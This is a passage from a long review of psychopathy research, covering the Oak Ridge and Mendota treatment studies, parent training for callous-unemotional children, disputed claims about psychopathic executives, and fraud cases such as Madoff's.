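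Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, describe how patients came to run most of the programme themselves, with little professional supervision, and could not opt out. Groups of naked men spent up to two weeks in a closed room called the Total Encounter Capsule, where they received food through tubes in the wall. Staff gave psychopathic patients LSD, alcohol and other drugs to break down their glibness and make them more anxious and dependent. Patients who did not comply could end up in a disciplinary programme.

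*Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (Rice, Harris and Cormier, 1992) studied 176 men who had spent at least two years in the therapeutic community. The researchers matched most of these men with untreated offenders of similar age, criminal history and current offence. Nearly all the untreated men had gone to prison instead. The researchers used old files to score everyone on the PCL-R, classed those who scored 25 or more as psychopathic, and searched police and hospital records covering about ten years on average.

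| Group | Violent reoffending: Oak Ridge | Violent reoffending: untreated | Any reoffending: Oak Ridge | Any reoffending: untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic | 77% | 55% | 87% | 90% |
| Not psychopathic | 22% | 39% | 44% | 58% |

The programme apparently helped the less psychopathic men and made the psychopathic men more violent, though no more likely to reoffend in general. Robert Hare later cited this kind of evidence when he warned that therapy may make psychopaths worse.

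The study cannot support such a broad conclusion, mainly because the Oak Ridge programme was unlike any ordinary therapy. Rice and colleagues considered it unsuitable for psychopathic patients. Any harm it did could have come from the drugs, the coercion or the influence of other violent men, none of which treatment requires.

The study also compared men in a hospital with men in prison, without assigning them at random. The men were matched on age and crimes but not, for example, on mental illness. If psychosis was more common among the less psychopathic patients, ordinary psychiatric care might explain why they did better than similar men in prison. Psychopathic patients also spent more time in seclusion and in the disciplinary programme, and men who had been through more of this reoffended more. Skeem and colleagues point out that researchers had apparently never checked whether the harmful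 effect remained after adjusting for this difference.

In 2020 Morgan held Barker, his successor Gary Maier and the province liable to former patients. He ruled that degrading the patients was "part of the design", not a side effect (northeastNOW, *Psychiatrists, Ontario government liable for horrific patient abuse*, 2020). An appeal court reversed the finding of assault but upheld the finding that the defendants had breached their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interests of someone in one's care. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal (*His Majesty the King in Right of Ontario v. Reginald Barker*, 2023).

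A second study often cited for the same pessimism involved much milder programmes. Hare and his colleagues followed 278 men from seven English prisons, some of whom had taken short courses in anger management and social skills. Overall psychopathy scores made no difference to how treatment affected reconviction. But among men with high Factor 1 scores, which reflect charm and callousness, 86% of those treated reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of those untreated. Hare's group suggested that such men might learn in treatment how to exploit people better. Skeem and colleagues doubt this, because the same pattern appeared for educational and vocational training, and a vocational course seems unlikely to teach anyone to manipulate people. The men were also not assigned to courses at random, so those who took them may have differed from the start.

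### Is good behaviour in treatment a bad sign?

The strongest support for the idea that psychopathic men learn to pretend to have reformed came from Seto and Barbaree (1999), *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism*. They studied 283 sex offenders who had attended group treatment in an Ontario prison. Each man had a rating based on his conduct in sessions, the quality of his homework, and how motivated and changed he seemed. Seto and Barbaree had predicted that men with better ratings would reoffend less.

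They divided the men into four groups, splitting them at the midpoint on both psychopathy and treatment behaviour. The men who were high in psychopathy and had behaved well in treatment were the most likely to commit a serious new offence. Skeem and colleagues report that they were more than five times as likely to do so as the other three groups combined, while the later follow-up gives the figure as almost four times. One interpretation was that these men were skilled manipulators who deceived the staff and then their victims.

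That follow-up, *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005), traced the same men for longer and used fuller records from a national police database. Psychopathy still predicted reoffending, but treatment behaviour did not, and men who combined high psychopathy with good treatment behaviour were no longer at special risk. The longer follow-up did not explain the change. When the researchers compared the two sets of records directly, they found smaller differences between the groups in the fuller set, so offences missing from the first set probably account for much of the original result.

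Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2006), in *Sex Offenders' Response to Treatment and Its Association with Recidivism*, found signs of the opposite pattern. Among men who scored 25 or more on the PCL-R, those who had responded worse to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner. This result was no longer significant without the men who had dropped out.

High scorers often make a poor impression in treatment. In a more conventional therapeutic community in Saskatoon, researchers rated 80 patients' motivation and improvement from 1 (none) to 4 (substantial). Patients with PCL-R scores of 27 or more averaged 1.6 for motivation and 1.3 for improvement, while those with scores of 17 or less averaged 2.8 and 2.3. The high scorers stayed for an average of 104 days and the low scorers for 242. Patients manipulating staff to win release would presumably have stayed longer and tried harder.

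Good behaviour in a programme is only weak reassurance, though it is not a warning sign. Staff are watching, and a good report may bring parole closer, so a selfish man with some patience would cooperate whatever he planned to do afterwards. His cooperation mainly shows that he can follow rules when he has a reason to. This is still worth knowing about someone impulsive, since many of the Saskatoon patients apparently could not keep cooperating.

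### Mendota and other programmes for offenders

The best evidence that treatment can change the conduct of people high in psychopathic traits comes from teenagers. Wisconsin opened the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in 1995 for boys whom ordinary juvenile prisons could not control. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice service that rates crime programmes, Mendota is based on the idea that punishing a defiant boy makes him more defiant, which brings more punishment, until he has no stake left in behaving well. Mendota's staff try to break this cycle by rewarding good behaviour and by giving a boy who acts out more therapy as well as tighter security. Maier, the former head of the Oak Ridge unit, co-wrote a 1988 paper setting out this "decompression" method.

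The programme needs a lot of staff. It has one psychologist for every 20 boys, while ordinary institutions had one for about every 75. Mental health professionals run it, and the boys have single rooms in units of about 15.

*Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders with Psychopathy Features* (Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues, 2006) followed 141 boys with high scores on the youth version of the psychopathy checklist. Fifty-six had received the full treatment at Mendota, and 85 had spent most of their sentences in ordinary institutions. Over the two years after release, the boys from ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely as the Mendota boys to commit a violent offence. But the proportion who reoffended overall did not differ between the two groups.

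Prison staff decided which boys stayed at Mendota, so the groups may have differed before treatment. This could have worked against the programme, because the boys sent back to ordinary institutions were those staff thought more likely to benefit from the usual services. An earlier evaluation of 248 boys, not selected for psychopathy, was biased in the programme's favour. It counted boys as treated only if they stayed until Mendota recommended their release, which probably excluded some of the failures. Like the later study, it found that treated boys went longer before committing a violent offence, with no difference for minor offences. Both studies adjusted for many differences between the groups and got similar results, so the reduction in violence is probably real, though only a randomised trial could establish its size.

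The lack of any effect on general reoffending matters for trust, because a boy who steals but no longer assaults people is safer to be near, yet he still can't be trusted with money. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that non-violent crime depends more on circumstances than on personality. Both evaluations counted criminal charges, so they do not show whether the boys felt more guilt.

Evidence on adults is much thinner. *Treatment of youth and adults with psychopathic traits detained in forensic settings* (Ribeiro da Silva, Maçãs de Carvalho and Garofalo, 2024) found five studies that compared specialised treatment with usual treatment. Four covered 653 young people. Two of these measured reoffending and suggested that treatment could reduce it. The other two measured psychopathic traits, which fell in one study and did not change in the other. The only adult study had 64 participants, and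 treatment made their later offences less serious but not less frequent.

For violent offenders in general, *Effectiveness of psychological treatments for violent offenders* (2018) pooled 27 studies and estimated that treatment reduced reoffending by about 10 to 11%. Many such programmes try to change habits and attitudes that lead to crime, such as blaming the victim, and don't try to increase remorse. Offenders can learn to behave differently, for example by walking away from an argument, without feeling differently about the other person.

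Skeem and colleagues also studied 871 psychiatric patients in the community, 72 of whom they classed as psychopathic. Patients who received enough outpatient treatment were less violent afterwards, whether or not they were classed as psychopathic. The researchers adjusted for differences in who received treatment, but patients who keep their appointments may be calmer to begin with in ways the adjustment missed. The same problem affects a ten-year study of adolescent sex offenders. Among offenders with high psychopathy scores, 30% of those who completed treatment committed a new violent offence, compared with 80% of those who dropped out.

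In the University of Toronto profile, Larsen says that decades of Canadian studies contain no evidence that psychopathic people are untreatable or that treatment makes them worse. He is right that nobody has shown they can't be treated, but the Oak Ridge and English prison results are evidence of harm, though weak and open to other explanations. Larsen also mentions growing evidence that conventional programmes help. Research on adolescents supports this, but there are too few controlled studies of adults to show the same for them.

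### Where callous-unemotional traits come from

Twin studies find that callous-unemotional traits are substantially heritable. These studies compare identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that differ between people. The more alike identical twins are relative to fraternal twins, the more influence researchers attribute to genes. The results seemed at first to suggest that lack of guilt is more or less fixed from birth, which would make treating it in childhood pointless.

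*Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits* describes how some researchers inferred from the early findings that parenting mattered less to the bad behaviour of callous children, and so that treatment through the parents would do less for them. The conclusion about treatment doesn't follow, because heritability concerns why children differ under existing conditions, and treatment changes those conditions. Schools, for example, teach children to read even though reading ability is also heritable.

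Later work suggests that both genes and upbringing contribute to callous-unemotional traits. Children with warm parents tend to have lower levels of these traits later on, and Zhong and Chan (2025) concluded from a meta-analysis that maltreatment increases the risk of developing them. Such studies cannot easily separate the two influences. For example, *Maternal psychopathic traits prospectively predict youth callous-unemotional traits* reports a link between mothers' traits and their children's, but a callous mother may pass on her genes, raise her child coldly, or both. Trials that change how parents behave are better evidence of the effect of upbringing, because the child's genes stay the same.

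### Parent training with and without emotion coaching

In the standard treatment for young children with conduct problems, a therapist teaches the parents to praise good behaviour and to respond to bad behaviour calmly and consistently, usually with time-out. *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2022) summarises evidence that callous-unemotional children respond less to time-out. Parents found rewards equally effective whether or not a child had these traits. In the repeated games described earlier, withholding a reward has the same effect as imposing an equal penalty, but the two apparently affect these children differently. Someone who relies on them to behave may do better to offer a reward for keeping an agreement than to threaten a punishment for breaking it.

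Several teams have added lessons on emotion to treatment, reasoning that a child who notices other people's distress might come to care about it. In a 2012 trial by Mark Dadds and colleagues, 195 children aged 6 to 16 received parent training with or without practice in recognising emotions. Among children high in callous-unemotional traits, the added practice improved empathy and conduct. But the gains in recognising emotions and sharing feelings did not explain the gains in conduct, which may have come from the exercises giving parents and children more friendly time together.

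Fleming and colleagues compared the two approaches in 43 families with a callous-unemotional child aged 3 to 7. In both groups, a therapist watched through a one-way mirror and coached parents over a headset, first in play and praise, then in time-out. In the adapted version, therapists also coached parents to be warm and affectionate, let children earn tokens for good behaviour, and spent seven sessions teaching the child to recognise and respond to distress. The table gives the share of children whose parent-rated scores improved by more than measurement error could explain.

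| Measure at the end of treatment | Standard training | Adapted training |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conduct problems | 87% | 88% |
| Callous-unemotional traits | 27% | 40% |
| Affective empathy | 13% | 6% |

The percentages are rough because each group had only about 15 children, and a child is less likely to count as improved on a less precise scale. Parents who had spent months on the training may also have been inclined to see progress. But the same parents rated the children on all three measures, so wishful thinking does not easily explain why they saw so much more progress in conduct than in empathy.

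The lessons on emotion made no clear difference to empathy. In the three months after treatment, however, children in the standard group lost some of their progress on conduct, while those in the adapted group kept theirs. The difference was statistically significant on only one measure, the number of behaviours that parents considered a problem. Since empathy hardly changed in either group, the tokens or the extra warmth are at least as likely as the lessons to explain the difference.

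McMahon, Kerns and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot RCT integrating PMT and emotion coaching for children with callous-unemotional traits*, tested a different programme, also with 43 children. Conduct and callous-unemotional traits improved significantly both with and without emotion coaching. The few differences between the groups favoured coaching, including on conduct and emotion recognition.

### Did conduct improve without a change in the traits?

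The newest meta-analysis of these treatments, *Treatment of childhood disruptive behavior disorders and callous-unemotional traits* by Perlstein, Fair and colleagues, covers 60 studies with 9,405 children. Conduct problems fell by 1.08 standard deviations among callous-unemotional children and by 1.01 among other children with conduct problems. The callous-unemotional children had more severe problems both before and after treatment, which may be why clinicians thought treatment did not work for them. A study of about 400 adolescents in family therapy, *Callous-Unemotional Traits Do Not Predict Functional Family Therapy Outcomes for Adolescents*, also found that the traits did not hinder treatment.

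Callous-unemotional traits fell by only 0.09 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. In studies of treatments that addressed parenting, they fell by 0.21. On average, then, conduct improved a lot while the traits changed little or not at all. Perlstein and colleagues caution that few of the studies were randomised trials. In studies without a control group, some of the improvement in conduct may be the natural recovery of children who entered treatment when their behaviour was at its worst.

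Some trials report much larger changes in the traits. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* describes one in which 66 families received either parent training at home or ordinary services. In the trained group, scores for psychopathic traits fell by 0.95 standard deviations, and most of this drop lasted 20 months. That figure compares children with their own earlier scores, not with the control group, so it probably overstates the effect. The traits fell more where mothers had become less harsh and more consistent. Even with the caveat about its size, the drop is a good reason not to regard the traits as fixed.

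These results fit the view that people can learn to behave well without first learning to feel guilty. They are weaker evidence that such people become trustworthy. Most of the children were young, and the ratings came largely from parents, who mainly know how their child behaves when a parent is there to praise or punish. Fleming's standard group lost progress within three months of the end of treatment, which suggests that some of the improvement may last only as long as parents keep up the training.

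## Workplace studies and the claim that many executives are psychopaths

Few managers are supervised as closely as young children, whose parents can praise or punish much of what they do. Companies decide whom to trust with that much freedom by interviewing people, appraising their work and promoting those who seem to do it well. News reports often claim that these methods let in many psychopaths. The figures range from 4% of managers to 20% of chief executives, compared with about 1% of the general public. If these figures were right, either companies would be choosing very badly or people with little guilt would be holding responsible jobs without much trouble.

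### The 203 professionals

The 4% comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), which studied 203 people in the American offices of seven companies. Paul Babiak, a consultant, was advising the companies on leadership. The companies had chosen all 203 for management development, training for staff who might take on more responsibility. Over three-quarters were men, and the average age was 46. Twenty-one were chief executives, presidents or division presidents, 92 were vice-presidents or directors, 45 held other management posts, and 45 managed nobody.

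Babiak scored everyone on the PCL-R himself, using notes from his meetings with them, his observations of them at work and socially, and conversations with their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. He left out the items on revocation of conditional release and criminal versatility, which did not apply to this sample, and scaled up the total from the other 18 items. He discussed some of the scores with Hare, but there was no second rater.

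The average score was 3.6 out of 40, compared with about 22 for male offenders, and 80% of the sample scored 3 or less. Nine people (4.4%) scored 25 or more, and eight of them (3.9% of the sample) reached the usual threshold for psychopathy of 30. To compare the sample with the public, the researchers converted the scores to the scale of the checklist's shorter screening version. On that scale, 5.9% of the professionals scored 13 or more, against 1.2% of a community sample, though the professionals' average was slightly lower than the community's.

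The distribution of the high scores looks odd. Twelve people scored about 22 or more on the PCL-R, and eight of them reached the threshold of 30. If psychopathy varies by degree, we would expect more people just below the threshold than above it. Perhaps Babiak happened to meet eight extreme cases. But a single rater who has come to think of someone as a psychopath may also score that person high on every item, and the items in this sample did agree with one another unusually closely.

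Even without this problem, 4% would not be a rate for executives, because only a tenth of the sample held the most senior jobs. Babiak and colleagues give the ranks of seven of the nine people who scored 25 or more, and none was a chief executive: two were vice-presidents, two were directors, two were managers or supervisors, and one was another kind of manager. The sample was also not random, since the companies were Babiak's clients and picked the participants. Even if it had been random, with only eight high scorers the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

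### Good talkers, poor colleagues

The companies also had their own ratings for about two-thirds of the sample. In a "360-degree" assessment, five to ten people who worked with the participant rated him anonymously, though he usually chose them. Participants also had a performance appraisal, usually from their immediate boss. The table shows how these ratings correlated with PCL-R scores.

| Rating | Correlation with PCL-R total |
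|---|---|
| Communication | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.41 |
| Management style | −0.49 |
| Being a team player | −0.71 |

Babiak and colleagues concluded that psychopathy has more to do with style than with substance, and that a good manner can hide poor work. This may be right, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than they look. They are based on rank order, and four-fifths of the sample scored between 0 and 3, so they largely reflect differences among people nobody would call psychopathic. When the researchers compared the nine highest scorers with everyone else, the nine were rated better only on communication and worse on everything else, which would include strategy and creativity.

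The figure of −0.71 for teamwork is also suspiciously large for two separate measurements of personality and behaviour. The researchers collected the companies' ratings separately from the PCL-R scores and describe the two as independent. But before scoring the participants, Babiak had talked to their colleagues, probably including some who supplied the ratings. A complaint that a participant took all the credit could then have raised his PCL-R score and lowered his teamwork rating.

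The way the companies chose people for the programme may also have exaggerated the split between charm and competence. Suppose a company picks people who either do their jobs well or impress others in meetings. Anyone chosen who does the job badly must be impressive in meetings, so charm and competence will seem opposed among those chosen, even if they are unrelated in the company as a whole.

### Where the larger figures came from

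Reporters soon inflated the 4%. Mediaite ran the headline "Psychological Study Finds That One In Four Bosses Are Secretly Psychopaths", which overstated the figure about sixfold, though the article itself quoted the correct percentage.

The claim about Wall Street has even less evidence to support it. In *The Financial Psychopath Next Door*, DeCovny (2012) wrote in a magazine for investment professionals that Hare's studies had found a 10% rate of psychopathy in financial services, but Hare had done no such study. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *A game of telephone fools the Times* (2012), the Huffington Post and Business Insider repeated the figure, The Week picked it up from them, and the critic William Deresiewicz opened an essay in the New York Times with it.

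John Grohol, editor of the website Psych Central, had debunked the figure two months earlier by asking Hare about it. Hare replied, as reported in Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath*, that the 10% did not come from him or his colleagues. He added that even the 4% cannot be generalised to managers, chief executives or the financial industry. The Times printed a correction that replaced 10% with 4% and warned that the sample was not representative.

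The claim that one in five CEOs is a psychopath started with a conference talk. In 2016 the Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says* announced results from the doctoral research of Nathan Brooks, who worked with Katarina Fritzon and Simon Croom. In a survey of 261 professionals in supply chain management, 21% had "clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits". CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* later described the 261 professionals as senior executives, and its headline placed psychopaths in "the CEO office". Supply chain management covers work such as purchasing and shipping, and presumably few of the 261 ran a company.

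The announcement did not include the name of the test or the cut-off. In the pooled studies of the general public described earlier, instruments outside the PCL-R family gave rates more than four times as high as those within it. Comparing 21% on one measure with 1% on another is therefore weak evidence of whether these professionals differ from anybody else. The researchers had also developed a screening tool and hoped to persuade companies that they needed one, telling them to test candidates' character before their skills. Any such tool would have the false-positive problem described earlier.

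Brooks and Fritzon had also suggested a rate of up to one in five in a review paper, which the journal retracted in June 2017. According to Retraction Watch (2018), Fritzon said she had accidentally paraphrased another student's thesis, believing that the passage was by Brooks. By her account, the problem was copied wording in a description of an existing theory, so the retraction does not show that the 21% figure was wrong. She and Brooks had rewritten and resubmitted the paper but were still waiting for a decision in January 2018.

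The same group later gave a different figure. In *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths*, Croom (2021) wrote that 12% of senior leaders display "a range of psychopathic traits", a much weaker claim than his headline. He gave no test or threshold for this figure either, and he too compared it with the 1% for the general public.

An older study often cited beside these figures, Board and Fritzon's *Disordered Personalities at Work* (2005), compared 39 senior managers with psychiatric patients and offenders in secure care. It used questionnaire scales for personality disorders and did not measure psychopathy directly. The managers scored higher than the offenders on the histrionic, narcissistic and obsessive-compulsive scales, which the NZ Herald summarised as charm, lack of empathy and perfectionism. They scored much lower on the antisocial, borderline and paranoid scales. But histrionic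 personality mainly involves seeking attention, which is fairly common among people whose jobs involve giving presentations, and a perfectionist can have a normal conscience. Fradera (2013), in *Workplace psychopathy*, a digest of a review by Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld, adds that the questionnaire was not well validated.

Nobody has measured psychopathy in a representative sample of executives, so there is no reliable figure for how common it is among them. Even chief executives known for enormous frauds may not meet the criteria for a diagnosis. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* reports that six such executives whom researchers rated on the PCL-R scored above average but below the diagnostic threshold.

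### Becoming a leader and being good at it

Researchers can still ask whether people with more psychopathic traits are more likely to become leaders, without deciding who counts as a psychopath. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) pooled 92 samples and looked separately at becoming a leader, how effective leaders are, and "transformational" leadership, which means inspiring people and attending to their individual needs.

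| Outcome | Overall | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a leader | Weak positive | Weak positive | Almost none |
| Effectiveness | Weak negative | Weak positive | Negative |
| Transformational leadership | Moderate negative | Negative | Negative |

A weak link between psychopathy and becoming a leader cannot produce the rates in the headlines. Suppose the correlation is 0.1, a conventional value for a weak effect, both traits follow bell curves, and one person in ten becomes a leader. If 1% of the population is above some cut-off for psychopathy, about 1.5% of leaders will be. Credé said in an Iowa State University press release that there is "simply no evidence" of psychopaths filling every executive suite.

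Part of the link may be due to boldness rather than a lack of guilt. The researchers describe psychopathic tendencies in business as a mixture of boldness, impulsivity and meanness, and boldness alone could help someone become a leader. They also found small curved relationships for all three outcomes. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggested that a moderate level of these traits might be best for a leader, because someone with very little boldness struggles to make decisions in uncertain times. That would be a reason for a company to promote bold people, but not to want callous ones.

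Harms described the difference between the sexes as a double standard in which "men are getting away with it". That is plausible, because many of the effectiveness measures were ratings by other people, who may resent behaviour in a woman that they would excuse in a man. But the traits may also take different forms in men and women. Croom found that men with high scores tended to be dominant and fearless, while women with high scores tended to be unconventional and to defy social norms. If so, the men's better ratings could partly reflect a more useful mixture of traits. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing people identical behaviour and varying only the leader's sex.

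These results are about leaders, whereas Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people to examine employees in general. People with more psychopathic traits did their own tasks less well and gave less voluntary help to colleagues. They also did more things that harm an employer or its staff, such as taking overlong breaks, committing sabotage and bullying people. Roth and Klehe call the effects substantial, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors* had found only weak ones in 2012.

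The effects were mostly stronger for secondary psychopathy, the impulsive kind, than for primary psychopathy, which fits the results for released prisoners. An employee who loses his temper or skips work may still care about the people he lets down. But primary psychopathy also predicted worse behaviour. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, notes that the data show only associations, so they cannot establish how the traits lead to bad behaviour at work. A worker who thinks his employer has cheated him may become both more callous and less willing to help.

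### When employees rate their bosses

Clive Boddy, a management researcher who has surveyed employees about their managers, gives the most negative account of psychopathic managers. *Extreme Managers, Extreme Workplaces* describes his theory that Western businesses promote "Corporate Psychopaths" because they will get a job done regardless of the consequences, and that these people make the whole organisation more ruthless once they reach the top.

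Boddy's main tool is a short checklist that he based on the interpersonal and affective items of the PCL-R. An employee with no clinical training uses it to describe a manager, and this description in effect serves as the diagnosis. The same employee usually also answers questions about the workplace, which are used to measure the harm the manager has done.

One study found that people who saw more psychopathic traits in their managers also thought their employers less socially responsible and less committed to staff. Because the same people gave both ratings, we can't tell how much of that link is real. Someone who hates a manager is likely to call the manager callous and the workplace miserable, whichever came first. Fradera points out that the error can also run the other way, since employees with a charming boss may think well of the whole company. A better design would ask half of a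 team about the boss and the other half about the workplace.

*The Mismeasure of Psychopathy* (2016), which Hare co-wrote, criticizes Boddy's checklist for covering only two of the four facets of psychopathy, which leaves out the impulsive and antisocial traits that Hare regards as part of the condition. The paper also objects to making a new scale from items in a copyrighted test, a question in which Hare has an obvious interest. For a study of trust, the missing facets are arguably an advantage, because the checklist does not count a manager's criminal past. But it relies on an employee's guess about whether the boss feels remorse. Boddy defended his measures in *The Development and Validity of the Psychopathy Measure–Management Research Versions* (2019), and Boddy, Taplin and colleagues argued in *Finding psychopaths in white-collar jobs* (2022) against researchers who doubt that successful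 psychopaths exist. Such people probably exist, but surveys of this kind are a poor way to count them or measure the harm they do.

*Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (PsyPost, 2023) describes a study in which subordinates rated their team's performance and the leader's own boss rated how well the leader led. Among leaders with a lot of power, mean ones received lower team performance ratings from their subordinates. This is what we would expect if power protects callous managers from the penalties that would otherwise restrain them. But the 2012 meta-analysis that Smith and Lilienfeld drew on in their review found an even weaker link between psychopathy and bad work among people in authority, so it is too early to treat the pattern as established.

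### Interviews, promotions, peer ratings and results

Job interviews probably reward psychopathic traits, though none of these studies observed an interview. An interview mostly tests how well someone talks, which was the one thing Babiak's highest scorers did better than their colleagues. In *Psychopathic leaders use surface acting to gain trust*, Dolan (2024) describes evidence that leaders with psychopathic tendencies gained their followers' trust by surface acting, which is showing an emotion without feeling it. Deep acting, which means trying to feel the emotion first, often backfired for them. The followers seem to have responded to the displayed emotion whether or not the leader felt it.

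Promotion does little to reward these traits and does not screen them out. In Babiak's sample, PCL-R scores were unrelated to rank (a correlation of 0.02) and to whether a company had marked someone as having high potential. Fradera wrote in a digest that high scorers held more senior positions, but the original figures do not show this. It is surprising that high scorers did not hold lower positions, given how much worse their appraisals were. Babiak and colleagues suggest that once executives have decided someone is a future leader, bad reviews no longer change their minds. Or the high scorers may have earned their rank years before, when their appraisals were better.

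The people who work with a manager every day seem best placed to notice these traits. Even allowing for double counting, teamwork and management ratings in Babiak's sample fell sharply as PCL-R scores rose. But the companies did not always act on what their staff told them, and some tolerated managers who threatened subordinates or berated them in public, even when the assessments had recorded it. During the study, companies dismissed two participants for poor performance, neither of whom had a high PCL-R score. They disciplined two who did have high scores, both of whom started legal action in response. Four cases prove little, but companies have a reason to avoid disciplining or dismissing a manager who is quick to sue.

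Financial returns are a useful measure of performance because managers cannot raise them through charm. *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2017), by Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner, compared 101 fund managers' returns over ten years with signs of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism in their nonverbal behaviour, which the researchers coded from videotaped interviews. Fortune (2017), which confused "psychopathic" with "psychotic", reported that the average return from 2005 to 2015 was 7.27% and that managers high in psychopathy were 0.88% behind. If those are annual figures in percentage points, $100 would have grown over ten years to about $202 with an average manager and $186 with a high scorer.

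The high scorers' low returns count against the belief that ruthlessness makes money, at least in a job where it ought to help. They are weaker evidence about people without guilt. The earlier studies of short video clips found that a person's manner gives only modest clues to psychopathic traits, so the coders may have been picking out managers who were showy or overconfident. Low returns are also not a breach of trust, since an honest manager can invest badly too. The difference took ten years of data to show, and during that time the high scorers' clients kept trusting them with money.

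Results can also look fine while a manager treats people badly. Harms told Medical News Today that psychopathic tendencies in leaders are unrelated to a company's bottom line, but that "their subordinates will still hate them." A company that promotes on quarterly figures alone would have no reason to pass over such a manager, so Landay recommends also talking to the manager's colleagues and subordinates.

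## Fraudsters and white-collar offenders: comparison studies and case reports

A fraudster has betrayed someone's trust, which is not necessarily true of a manager who bullies subordinates or earns poor returns. Victims of fraud hand over money, goods or access because they believe something false, so the fraudster is in the position of the trustee who keeps the €35. If a lack of guilt makes people untrustworthy, that lack should be easier to see in fraudsters than in men convicted of assault.

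*Editor's Introduction*, which opens a collection of articles on white-collar crime, notes that scholars long assumed white-collar offenders were basically normal, without the psychological problems common among street offenders. A later review by Clarkson and Darjee still describes their psychopathology as under-researched. The few existing studies are small and use different definitions of white-collar crime, but most cover non-violent offences that use deception for financial gain, such as embezzlement, tax fraud and bribery.

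### How fraud uses trust

A fraudster first needs a position from which asking for money seems normal. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pretending to Be Better Than They Are?*, describe a Chinese prisoner who had posed as a government official, offered to help someone buy a house cheaply and kept the deposit. Inside a company, a powerful supporter may provide the position. *Auditors experience with corporate psychopaths* sets out the theory that psychopathic employees rise by cultivating patrons, using less powerful colleagues as pawns, and convincing or avoiding the people whose job is to check on them. A thief with an ordinary conscience could also pose as an official or cultivate patrons in these ways.

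In affinity fraud, the offender belongs, or pretends to belong, to the victims' religious, ethnic or professional group, and this shared membership can take the place of a reference. Perri and Brody (2012), in *The optics of fraud*, argue that a shared affiliation can weaken the checks an organisation would normally make. In a survey of 1,030 Americans, *Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization* found that more religious people were more likely to choose an investor from their own group, and that general trust mattered less. The fraud can spread beyond the group, because outsiders may treat the members' confidence as evidence that someone has checked. *Affinity fraud and trust within financial markets* describes how trust between members can carry a fraud into markets where few people know each other personally.

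Next the victims need to see documents, such as contracts, receipts or account statements. Good records reassure them and delay requests for their money back. Suppose clients pay $100 million to an adviser who invests none of it. Their statements show growth of 10% a year, and at the end of each year they withdraw 5% of the stated balance. Even with no new clients, the cash lasts into the fourteenth year, by which time the statements show over $175 million. If the clients were nervous and withdrew 30% each year, the cash would run out in the fifth year.

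The adviser has to pay every small withdrawal request promptly, because paying late would make clients nervous. Keeping this up for years takes patience and attention to detail, which many people with high PCL-R totals lack.

### The Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff's fraud is unusually well documented, because he described it in court and the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated why the regulator had missed it. Madoff ran a genuine stockbroking business in New York and had chaired the Nasdaq stock market. Tufts Now's *The liars we've been binge-watching are more like us* (2022) cites his scheme as an example of social proof, the habit of taking other people's behaviour as a guide, because friends and business acquaintances led one another into it.

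Madoff pleaded guilty in March 2009 and told the court that he had put clients' money in a bank account and sent them statements of trades that never happened. An accountant with a very small practice certified the firm's books, and the SEC later charged him with failing to carry out a genuine audit.

According to the inspector general's 2009 report, the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. It conducted three examinations and two investigations but never verified his trading with an independent third party. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house, which would have had a record of any real trades. He later said he had expected a single call to the clearing house to expose him, but that the call never came. Meanwhile, he reassured hesitant investors by telling them that the SEC had already examined his business.

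The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when clients tried to withdraw about $7 billion during the financial crisis. Their account statements showed nearly $65 billion, most of it fictitious.

Madoff told the court he was sorry and ashamed. *Auditors experience with corporate psychopaths* cites Perri and Brody, who regard a lack of social conscience as typical of affinity frauds like his. Neither his apology nor his crime reveals what he felt, and the fraud did not depend on his feelings. It lasted because investors and regulators accepted evidence that Madoff supplied. Anyone who checked with the clearing house would have caught him, regardless of how guilty he felt.

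### White-collar offenders and honest employees

The largest comparison comes from Collins's 1991 dissertation, *White collar criminality*, which led to a 1993 article with Frank Schmidt. It compared 365 people in prison for white-collar crimes with 344 employees in positions of authority. Everyone completed five questionnaires, and a formula based on 15 of the questionnaires' 49 scales correctly classified about 90% of each group.

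Later researchers summarise the 1993 article as finding that the offenders were less responsible and reliable, more inclined to take risks and disregard rules, and also more anxious, outgoing and involved in extracurricular activities. The scale that best separated the groups was an integrity test, a questionnaire that employers use to predict theft and other misconduct. None of these measures assessed guilt directly. The anxiety does not fit the picture of psychopaths as fearless, although the offenders may have been anxious because they were awaiting release from prison.

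Even with 90% accuracy, the formula would have the false-positive problem described earlier if employers used it for hiring, because future offenders are rare among applicants.

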